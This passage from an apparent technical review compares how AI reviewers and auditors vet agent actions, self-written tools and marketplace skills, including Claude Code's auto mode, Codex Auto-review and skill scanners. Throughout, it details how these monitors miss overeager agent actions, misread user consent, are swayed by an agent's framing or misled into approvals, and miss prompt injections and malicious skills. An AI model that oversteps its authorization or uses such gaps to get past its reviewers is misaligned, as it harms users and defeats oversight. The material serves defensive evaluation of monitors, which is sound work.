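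The repaired tool is much safer than the draft, but it still deletes files without saving copies, and it may still clear subfolders, since the report did not mention them. If a bug in the new folder check makes the tool refuse the exports folder too, nobody will find out until the tool's first real use, because the pseudocode includes no second run. Each entry in EVOLVE's library contains the tool, its risk category and a description of what it does, but no record of what the user authorized. If the user later asks the agent to "free up space", the agent could retrieve the approved tool and delete exports that the user now wants to keep.

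### Who should write the repair

Having the auditor write the repair saves a step, because the auditor has already identified the problem, while the generator would have to reconstruct it from the report. In EVOLVE, the generator had also neglected explicit security instructions. The drawback is that the auditor then judges its own code.

Models are lenient toward code they have just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model saw the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it had written the patch in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Only telling a model that it had written the patch made little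 difference. EVOLVE makes each audit a separate call, which should avoid most of this bias.

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't correct the auditor's misunderstandings. If the auditor wrongly believes that comparing folder names is enough to confine the deletion tool to its permitted folder, it will write that comparison as the repair and then accept it. Fahim and colleagues recognized the same risk in SelfEvolve, where one model writes both the code and the tests.

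Repeated audits also raise the chance of admitting a flawed tool, because the loop stops at the first version the auditor accepts. Suppose three repairs all fail to fix a tool, and the auditor has a 14% chance of missing the flaw at each of the four audits. If the misses were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.86⁴, or about 45%. The real figure is probably lower, since an auditor that has found a flaw once is likely to find it again, and most tools don't need that many repairs. The limit of three repair rounds also caps the number of audits at which a flaw could be missed.

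Tests that the auditor didn't write offer a stronger check. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) had models find and repair weaknesses in AI-written web applications. Each repair had to pass functional tests and stop a working attack on the weakness. One set of 20 tasks involved fixing a single known weakness in a few files, which is close to the scale of a generated tool. ChatGPT-5 succeeded on the first attempt in 17 of them and by the third in the other three. In one of those three, the first two repairs passed every functional test while the attack still worked. In another, the first repair stopped the attack but broke part of the application. An auditor that only reads code could have accepted any of these failed repairs. Results were worse for whole applications. In the one written in PHP, the first repair broke the functions under test and left the attacks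 working. The second stopped the attacks, but the functions were still broken after the fourth repair.

In Cheng's small-scale cases, the model had an advantage because it received the attack test along with the code. *PatchBench* (2026) reports less encouraging results for recent agents. Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58.2% of the paper's vulnerability-repair tasks with a budget of $25 each. In 47 of its 87 failed repairs, the agent added a local check that guarded against the symptom but left the cause in place. Other repairs went too far and rejected harmless inputs. For the deletion tool, the first kind of failure might be a rule that protects only the folder named in the report.

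*Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) describes a simple way to catch some partial fixes. For each weakness, the study used one search pattern to check that the insecure code was gone and another to check that the required defense had replaced it. EVOLVE's second audit is not required to confirm that a specific defense is present.

Repairs can also damage sound code. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) found that models asked to improve security often fixed obvious flaws while adding new ones. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o revise programs ten times in a row, and 43.7% of the 96 sequences ended with more vulnerabilities than at the start. With explicit instructions to strengthen security, the figure was still 28.6%. These long sequences of general improvements overstate the danger of three targeted repairs, but they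 are a good reason not to raise the limit.

Chen and colleagues split the work between an agent that writes the new version and a gatekeeper that accepts or rejects it. The gatekeeper runs tests, checks for new vulnerabilities, limits the size of the change and confirms that protective code identified in advance remains. With static analysis as the only gate, 20.8% of sequences lost protection in ways that the rules didn't detect, compared with 2.1% with the full system. That comparison tests the whole set of checks, so it can't show how much the separation of roles contributed.

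This evidence suggests that who approves a repair, and on what basis, matters more than who writes it. An auditor can reasonably draft the fix, provided that the system runs the repaired tool again and a reader who did not write the fix compares it with the original report. The auditor can also reject the generator's draft and have the generator start over. This is often quick, since KubeIntellect writes a tool in seconds, and the auditor then doesn't have to judge its own code. EVOLVE's developers did not compare the two approaches.

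## Choosing what the auditor sees and how much it reasons

Besides the code, designers can give an auditor the user's request, the generator's explanation, the output of earlier tools, a record of a test run or a scanner's report. They can also have the auditor answer at once or reason first. The two best-documented reviewers in wide use are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. Both judge actions that a coding agent is about to take, which can include running a script the agent has just written. Neither decides which tools enter a library, so their error rates apply only partly to tool auditing.

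### What auto mode's reviewer sees

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reported the launch of auto mode on March 24 as an alternative to letting the agent act with no permission checks. Most actions never reach the reviewer model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can freely read and search files, and write files inside the project folder, where version control makes changes easy to inspect. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer, which at launch was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

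An agent can therefore save a new script in the project without review, and the reviewer first judges the script when the agent tries to run it. The reviewer's instructions are to assess what the script would do, not just the command that starts it. Auto mode also suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as a user's standing approval of every Python command, because scripts could otherwise run without review.

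The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including any code in them. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that it owns the files it wants to delete. It removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the reviewer doesn't see the page, but it does see the agent trying to send passwords without a request from the user.

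The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", it may have found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic tested two other combinations but gives no figures for either. Adding the explanations and outputs made the reviewer worse on real cases of agents overstepping, possibly because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the verdict. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

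### What it blocks

Auto mode has more than twenty default block rules, in four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a repository's history; mass-deleting cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside repository; searching for usable credentials |
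| Bypassing review or affecting others | Deploying to production; changing jobs that the agent did not create |

After checking these rules, the reviewer looks for exceptions, such as installing a package that the project already lists, and then considers what the user authorized. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize deleting branches on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

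When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or ends the process if nobody is there. Like EVOLVE's cap on repairs, this limits how many chances the agent has to get something past the reviewer.

### A fast first stage and a reasoning second stage

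The reviewer model first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic measured how often the reviewer wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed actions, using three sets: 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions (in which an agent went further than the user would have approved), and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

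| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release actions that the first stage blocked, but it never sees the ones the first stage allowed, so it can only reduce false alarms and add misses. These figures imply that the second stage released about 95% of the blocked harmless actions, 11% of the blocked overeager ones and 4% of the blocked leaks. Without the second stage, the reviewer would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions instead of 40.

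The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so it is imprecise, but it is more informative than the 5.7% because the actions were real. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misread the user's consent. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no fix whose benefit outweighed the other errors it caused.

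The table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two stages also have different instructions. Liu and Gao (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Trusting the Tool*, running one DeepSeek model with and without reasoning on 374 C or C++ functions. Half contained a known vulnerability, and the other half were the repaired versions. With reasoning, the model found 78% of the vulnerable functions, up from 45%. But it judged only 36% of the repaired ones safe, down from roughly 73%, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

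Reasoning made that model more suspicious, whereas auto mode's second stage is more lenient than its first, so a designer can't assume that more reasoning will shift errors in a particular direction. More reasoning can also use up the token budget before the model reaches a verdict. Liu and Gao used the low setting because this often happened at the default setting, with a budget of 32,000 tokens.

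Auto mode's first stage exists mainly to save time and money across thousands of routine actions. An auditor that admits tools to a library has far fewer items to read, so it could reason about every one.

### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate Codex agent approves or denies requests to go beyond those limits, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives two reasons for using a separate agent: the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the boundary as an obstacle, and a separate decision is easier to test. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its low reasoning setting.

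This reviewer sees more than the one in auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action under review, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The snapshot doesn't include how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

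The team measured recall on separate tests.

| Test | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections: running outside code, leaking secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| The same test with all categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, counted as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in the sequence | 96.1% |

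The third figure appears only in a footnote, but it matters most for an auditor of destructive tools because the 99.3% leaves out deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the miss rate for serious cases is lower than 9.8%, but they don't give a corrected figure. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83% recall on overeager actions, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real.

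The main evidence on false alarms is that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve. It is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, since users approve nearly everything.

The reviewer can also miss what a tool does inside the sandbox. If an agent writes a tool that deletes old files in a folder where Codex may write, the tool runs without review. Trębacz and colleagues add that people and automated tests have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

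After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve one retry of the exact action the reviewer denied, but not similar actions later. The reviewer still checks the retry and can deny it again.

### How both reviewers have changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default on several plans from August 14. By November, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a configuration for health data. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

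Anthropic now also tells the reviewer whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, and whether a repository has unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. The system looks up these facts itself, so they don't depend on the agent's account. Leaking data is now among the actions that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks for it.

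Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did.

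Codex has changed its reviewer model too, and Yang and colleagues tested a version with GPT-5.6 Luna. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026) describes an update on August 5 that set safer defaults for reviewing models with strong hacking abilities.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time without restrictions and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test reveals very little about auto mode's reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

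### When more information helps

Anthropic found that tool outputs made its reviewer worse, while OpenAI includes them in its reviewer's input. Yang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two choices. They had nine models, in ten settings, judge the same recorded actions with different inputs. They tested the models with the user's original request, and again with an added statement of what the user had permitted. The table gives the share of out-of-scope actions that the models approved.

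| Reviewer's input | Original request | Permitted scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Plus tool outputs | 62% | 2% |
| Plus each target's current owner, status and similar facts | 59% | 1% |

Tool outputs helped the models catch out-of-scope actions only when the models were also given the user's limits. A command to cancel a job may contain just an identifier, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier search. The owner's name is useful if the user has set a limit such as "only my jobs", because otherwise the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. For job cancellations with a stated scope, adding the outputs cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%.

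With the original requests, the extra information reduced false alarms from 25% to 16%. The reviewer's input contained no planted instructions, so the test doesn't address Anthropic's other reason for removing tool outputs.

A stronger model didn't make up for missing authorization. With the original requests, GPT-5.6 Sol approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope Codex actions, compared with 77 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing both risk and the user's intent, but a model can only recognize intent if its input contains some evidence of it.

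### Reading code or watching it run

Reviewers can also see what a command did. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of the files it changed, the protected data it read and the connections it attempted. On one set of software tasks, the median size was 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of a command and 0.9 kilobytes for the report, so the reviewer doesn't have to search through thousands of routine events.

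To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then varied the reviewer's input.

| Reviewer's input | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
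| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command alone and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The row for predicted effects is the closest to an auditor that reads code without running it, because a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to. Reading the code prevented harm about as well as watching it run, but the reviewer still blocked most of the harmless tools. Some of the tools were compiled programs, which are much harder to read than scripts, so an auditor of ordinary Python functions should do better.

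Adding the dialogue to the observed effects made the results slightly worse, probably because the user in the benchmark never wanted the deletion. An auditor of a deletion tool would still need to see the user's request.

Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on these tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's reviewer model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 6.9% when they replaced the built-in reviewer with Caper's. Auto mode's reviewer sees a script's code if the agent wrote it earlier in the same transcript, but in these tasks the tools were already in the project. The reviewer could also miss the code when an agent reuses its own tool in a later session, since that session's transcript would contain the command but not the code.

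Caper instructs the reviewer not to treat a run with no harmful effect as proof of safety, because a single run can miss harmful behavior. Running code still seems to help reviewers in general. OpenAI found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems in code changes, with fewer false alarms, when it could search the whole repository and execute code.

### Trusted intent and broken reports

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Flow Firewall*, take a middle position on untrusted text. Their system, TokenWall, checks information before it enters an agent's memory, reaches a tool or leaves the system. The auditor receives a compact record of where the information came from, where it is going and which passages look risky. It also receives a short summary of what the owner wants, based only on the owner's explicit requests and trusted system data. The auditor can use a web page or tool output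 as evidence about an action, but never as evidence that the owner wants it.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, audits most cases and passes the difficult ones to the larger Qwen3.6-Plus. In tests, 12.5% of 88 attacks succeeded, and 37 of 38 harmless cases went through. The best rival system let 14.7% of attacks succeed, only two more. The main experiments didn't test the trusted-intent rule separately, so its contribution is unknown.

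The small model normally returns its decision with scores for risk, uncertainty, possible impact and other factors, which help the system choose which cases to pass to the larger model. In tests, having the small model return only a decision raised the attack success rate to 28.4%, while removing the larger model instead raised it to 20.4%.

TokenWall blocks the action if the auditor's report is malformed, lacks a required field or arrives too late. This prevents a broken auditor from approving everything, but it can make the auditor look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues substituted Claude Opus 5.5 for the model behind Claude Code's reviewer, the reviewer missed 1 of 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10. It improved only because Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. The reviewer also blocked 134 of 224 authorized actions, up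 from 23.

An operator who blocks on failure should therefore count missing verdicts separately from real ones. Codex already distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

### Reasoning only about flagged calls

In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) replaces the fast first model with ordinary code. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools the task should need, the permitted values of some inputs and any required order. The code compares each of the agent's calls with the plan in about six microseconds. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, reviews only the calls that don't match.

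The reasoning model sees the request, the plan, the earlier calls without their outputs, the flagged call and the reason for the flag. It can also evaluate short expressions, for instance to check whether an email address appears in the request. If it doesn't give a usable answer, the flag stays. Each review takes about 3.6 seconds.

As in auto mode, the reasoning step can release only what the first step flagged. The auto mode figures in this comparison are calculated from Anthropic's error rates, while Shavit counted the releases directly.

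| | Harmless flags released | Dangerous flags released |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 95% | 11% of overeager actions; 4% of synthetic leaks |
| Shavit's reviewer | 32% (23 of 73) | 0.4% (1 of 238) |

Shavit's reviewer made fewer dangerous mistakes partly because it released far less. After its review, 34% of harmless tasks still contained a flagged call. The dangerous calls were also easier to recognize because they came from planted instructions and usually had little to do with the request, whereas an overeager action tends to resemble what the user wanted.

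These results come from replaying the logs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that often followed planted instructions. The same kind of attack failed in all 20 runs when Shavit tried it on GPT-5.2 with no defense, so a reviewer would have had nothing to prevent.

The plan draws on a fixed list of existing tools, so it can't include a tool that an agent writes during a task. The first check would flag every call to such a tool, sending far more work to the reasoning model than the reported costs account for.

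### Reports from scanners

Liu and Gao's main experiments tested how auditing models treat static analysis reports that are wrong. The experiments covered 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits. The researchers wrote their own analyzer, which lists the risky operations in a function and the checks that protect them. They then falsified some of its notes, either marking a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or marking an existing check as missing or ineffective (a false alarm).

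Adding all the accurate notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. False assurances lowered performance. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with accurate notes but 64% with false assurances about the same operations, and four of seven models in a later test lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because they led it to look for the check and find it.

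Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note shifted the verdicts toward its own claim, compared with accurate notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

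A value of zero would mean the models followed both kinds equally. The seven later models averaged 0.16, and six of them had a positive value. The exception, Kimi K2.6, labeled 79% of functions vulnerable even with accurate notes.

The models could usually detect a false assurance when they checked it. In its ordinary audits, the DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances. The main problem seems to be that a reassuring note leads the model to stop checking.

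Telling the model to be skeptical didn't reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but on new functions the gain was small and could have been due to chance. Removing the assurances wasn't a good solution either, because accurate ones helped the model find vulnerabilities.

A separate call that checked each claim against the code worked better. The auditor then received the confirmed claims and a list of those the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were accurate. For a second model, Qwen-Plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

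The experiments covered flaws in single C and C++ functions and used notes that the researchers had deliberately altered. Most of the models ran without reasoning. The experiments don't show how often an auditor would accept a false assurance about a destructive Python tool. But real scanners do produce false assurances. Huang and colleagues' scanner, for example, rated most tools with hidden malicious instructions as low risk.

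## Measuring what an auditor catches and misses

The largest labeled tests of models that read tool code use agent skills rather than tools that an agent wrote for itself. Agent skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people share on public marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* that attackers in one campaign put 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub despite its official checks.

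Skills come from strangers, some of whom want to do harm and hide it, whereas a tool that an agent writes for itself is usually meant to help. A scanner also reads a skill before any user has made a request, so it can only compare the skill with its advertised purpose. And because skills mix instructions with code, a scanner may have to recognize a harmful sentence in plain English, while an auditor of a generated Python function mostly reads code. Results for harmful code therefore apply better to generated tools than results for harmful instructions do. Neither is strong evidence of whether an auditor would catch a well-meant tool that deletes too much.

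### A perfect score on 100 skills

Hossain and colleagues tested their system, SkillVetBench, on 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub. A judge model reads the whole skill and rates it on several scales, including how far its effects can be undone. The system then runs skills labeled "suspicious" in a sandbox and relabels them "malicious" if the logs show harmful behavior. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, but the sandbox confirmed harm in only six. The other 72 kept the label "suspicious".

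The same team's shorter paper, *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), compares this with a language model given a plain prompt and reports that the model missed 26%. That figure covers only one category, skills that run unintended system commands, where the model missed 7 of 27. Across the six categories with results, it missed 23 of 69, or 33%, and it flagged 3 of the 22 harmless skills. The category closest to destructive tools, unsafe file operations, includes mass deletion and has only ten skills. The judge flagged all ten, and the model with the plain prompt flagged seven.

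Some of the published numbers don't fit a perfect score. The papers report a precision of 0.96 for the system, which would mean about three false alarms. They also report that four judge models flagged between 35% and 95% of skills. If the 95% refers to all 100 skills, the judge with that rate must have flagged at least 17 harmless ones, but if it refers to the malicious skills, that judge missed about four.

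Even at face value, catching 78 out of 78 malicious skills is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4%. If the miss rate is p, the chance of catching all 78 is (1 − p)⁷⁸, which falls to 5% when p is 3.8%. The same calculation allows a false positive rate of up to about 13% for the 22 harmless skills, and a miss rate of up to 26% for the ten skills with unsafe file operations. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same answers. Hossain and colleagues use a slightly stricter method and get upper limits of 5% for the overall miss rate and 15% for the false positive rate.

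Miss rates above zero are also uncertain in a small test. Auto mode's reviewer missed about nine of 52 overeager actions, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Another reviewer that missed five of the same 52 would have an interval of 4% to 21%, and a test of this size couldn't establish that it was better.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which test cases were drawn. They assume that the test cases are a random sample of what the auditor will review in use, which is rarely true.

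### Harmful code and harmful instructions

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that separates attacks in code from attacks in instructions. It contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from marketplaces and 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214. The researchers had a coding agent use each generated skill in a sandbox, and kept the skill only if system logs or a judge model confirmed the attack.

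They then ran twelve detector configurations on the whole set. The table shows three that use a language model and one that uses only fixed rules.

| Detector | Attacks in code caught | Attacks in instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry's scanner, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-5.4-mini | 99.2% | 74.8% | 15.5% |
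| Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4-mini | 96.5% | 83.1% | 36.6% |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 9.6% |

The first column of results is the most relevant to generated tools, and it is encouraging. Cisco's scanner caught about twice as many attacks in code with a language model as with rules alone, and both language models in the table are small.

But the nine categories of attack in code include stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom and opening a back door, and none of them is plain deletion. Hardly any user wants a tool that steals their own passwords, but a user might want something deleted, so an auditor that recognizes a deletion still has to work out whether the user wanted it.

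That seems hard, judging by the last column. The model-based detectors flagged between 15% and 37% of harmless skills, which, like malicious ones, install software, run commands and use passwords. Guo and colleagues conclude that whether a skill is dangerous usually depends on whether its actions fit its advertised task, which can't be determined from any single line of code.

### The same detector on different collections

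Among the 703 skills from marketplaces, 87% deliver malware in much the same way, and two accounts published 81% of them. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 88% of these skills but only 22% of the full benchmark. A test that used only real attacks would have ranked VirusTotal among the best detectors.

In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public sources and removed duplicates, leaving 9,740 skills, of which 7,505 were malicious and 2,235 harmless. They then trained simple text classifiers on part of the collection. The strongest learns which words are more common in malicious skills than in harmless ones, and does not use a language model.

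When Wang and colleagues split the skills at random into training and test sets, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.93, averaged over the two classes. When they tested it on sources it had not trained on, the score fell to 0.67. It still caught 95.6% of malicious skills there, but it also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. A detector can catch 95.6% by treating most unfamiliar skills as dangerous, so that figure is misleading without the false alarm rate. Among the ready-made scanners in the same study, those that raised few false alarms caught only a small fraction of the malicious skills.

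Language models should depend less on particular words, but their error rates also vary a lot between collections. The best evidence comes from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026). The study tested six detectors, four of which marketplaces already use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. It ran the model-based detectors with each of three models.

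The auditor skill-vetter, running on the model Qwen3.6, had the highest F1 score. It is a set of instructions that guides Claude Code through an audit. With Qwen3.6, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it missed 5.4% of malicious skills but flagged 31% of harmless ones.

Later in the study, the researchers ran the same detector, skill-vetter, with the same models on 154 malicious skills from another benchmark, SkillSafetyBench. It missed an average of 109 (71%) with Qwen3.6 and 52 (34%) with GPT-5.4. Someone who installed skill-vetter because of its 7% miss rate could therefore miss ten times as many skills like these as they expected. Generated tools differ from all of these collections more than the collections differ from one another, so I expect the miss rates to change again.

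### Why detectors miss harmful skills

Yang and colleagues read the reports and logs for every miss to check whether the detector had noticed the harmful part of the skill. They counted each combination of skill, detector and model separately.

Detectors that use only fixed rules missed harmful skills mostly because no rule flagged the harmful behavior. This accounts for 67% to 99% of their misses, depending on the detector, after excluding mislabeled skills. Either no rule covered the behavior, or the harm was in plain English that the rules couldn't match.

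Detectors that use a language model usually did notice the harm and then let the skill through.

| Detector | Misses | Share in which it had found the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | 185 | 64.3% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 446 | 70.0% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 399 | 88.2% |
| skill-vetter | 167 | 90.4% |

Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners use severity ratings to turn findings into a verdict, and many findings were rated too low to block the skill. Making the ratings stricter isn't an easy fix. Undeclared network access, a common finding, appeared in 48% of malicious skills but also in 29% of harmless ones, so blocking every skill with that finding would block many useful ones.

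The other two detectors mostly made a correct finding and then dismissed it. In 92 of its 151 cases, skill-vetter dismissed harmful instructions because the skill contained no code to carry them out. In 20 it treated the problem as a quality issue, and in another 20 it found no direct harm. In the other 19 it advised the user to fix the problem before installing the skill but didn't block the unfixed version. AI-Infra-Guard gave similar reasons and also dismissed 120 findings as outside its scope. In 29 cases its final report omitted an earlier finding without explanation.

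Skill-vetter's most common reason wouldn't apply to a generated tool, which consists of code, but its other reasons could. For example, an auditor might notice that a deletion tool accepts any folder, recommend a check on the folder's name, and approve the tool anyway. Auto mode's reviewer also usually recognized the danger in the actions it wrongly allowed. Better code reading alone would therefore fix only a minority of the known misses by model-based auditors.

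False alarms had much the same cause. The detectors identified the operation correctly but misjudged whether it served the skill's purpose. Of the findings that led detectors to block harmless skills, 36% concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data, and nearly half of those were ordinary use of a service. One detector blocked a phone-call skill because it sent its access key to the company that had issued the key. Another 19% of findings concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but an attacker could control the input in only 1% of these.

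The researchers then added guidance to skill-vetter aimed at these causes and tried it on new skills. On 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills from MalSkillBench, GPT-5.4's misses fell from 11 to 6 and its false alarms from 66 to 9. On SkillSafetyBench, GPT-5.4's misses fell from 52 to 32 out of 154, but Qwen3.6's rose from 109 to 114. The guidance seems to help a model that already notices the harm, though the researchers didn't establish why Qwen3.6 differed.

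Verdicts also varied between identical runs. Yang and colleagues ran each model-based detector three times with Qwen3.6. On one collection of marketplace skills, skill-vetter gave inconsistent verdicts for 33% of the skills and AI-Infra-Guard for 64%. Total scores varied far less, because new errors largely replaced old ones. In repeated audits like EVOLVE's, the auditor may therefore catch a flaw once and miss it the next time.

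### What running the skill adds

Many of these errors come from guessing what a skill would do, so running the skill should help. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Devil Wears Markdown* on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had not used to develop their system.

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tries each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, taking only safe steps and recording any it refuses to take. The sandbox also logs file changes, network traffic and system activity. Fixed rules turn this record into a risk score, and a group of Qwen models then reads the skill and the evidence and gives a verdict. The researchers varied which evidence the Qwen models received.

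| Evidence besides the skill itself | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 21 |
| Matches from fixed rules | 52 | 3 |
| Sandbox record | 17 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | 5 |

The sandbox record reduced both kinds of error. The rule matches cut false alarms but doubled the number of misses. That resembles Liu and Gao's finding that reassuring notes from a scanner can stop a model from checking for itself, although Truong-Le and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Adding the rule matches to the sandbox record caught five more malicious skills, which is a small difference in a test of this size. The full system missed 15% of malicious skills, with a confidence interval of about 9% to 24%.

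Some of the improvement may come from Claude Opus 4.8's opinion of each skill rather than from running it. Opus is a stronger model than the Qwen models that give the verdict, and the sandbox record includes its notes on what it refused to do and why. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to let Opus read each skill without running it. Caper, the command reviewer described in the previous section, offers cleaner evidence that observing effects helps, because a factual report of those effects nearly eliminated false alarms.

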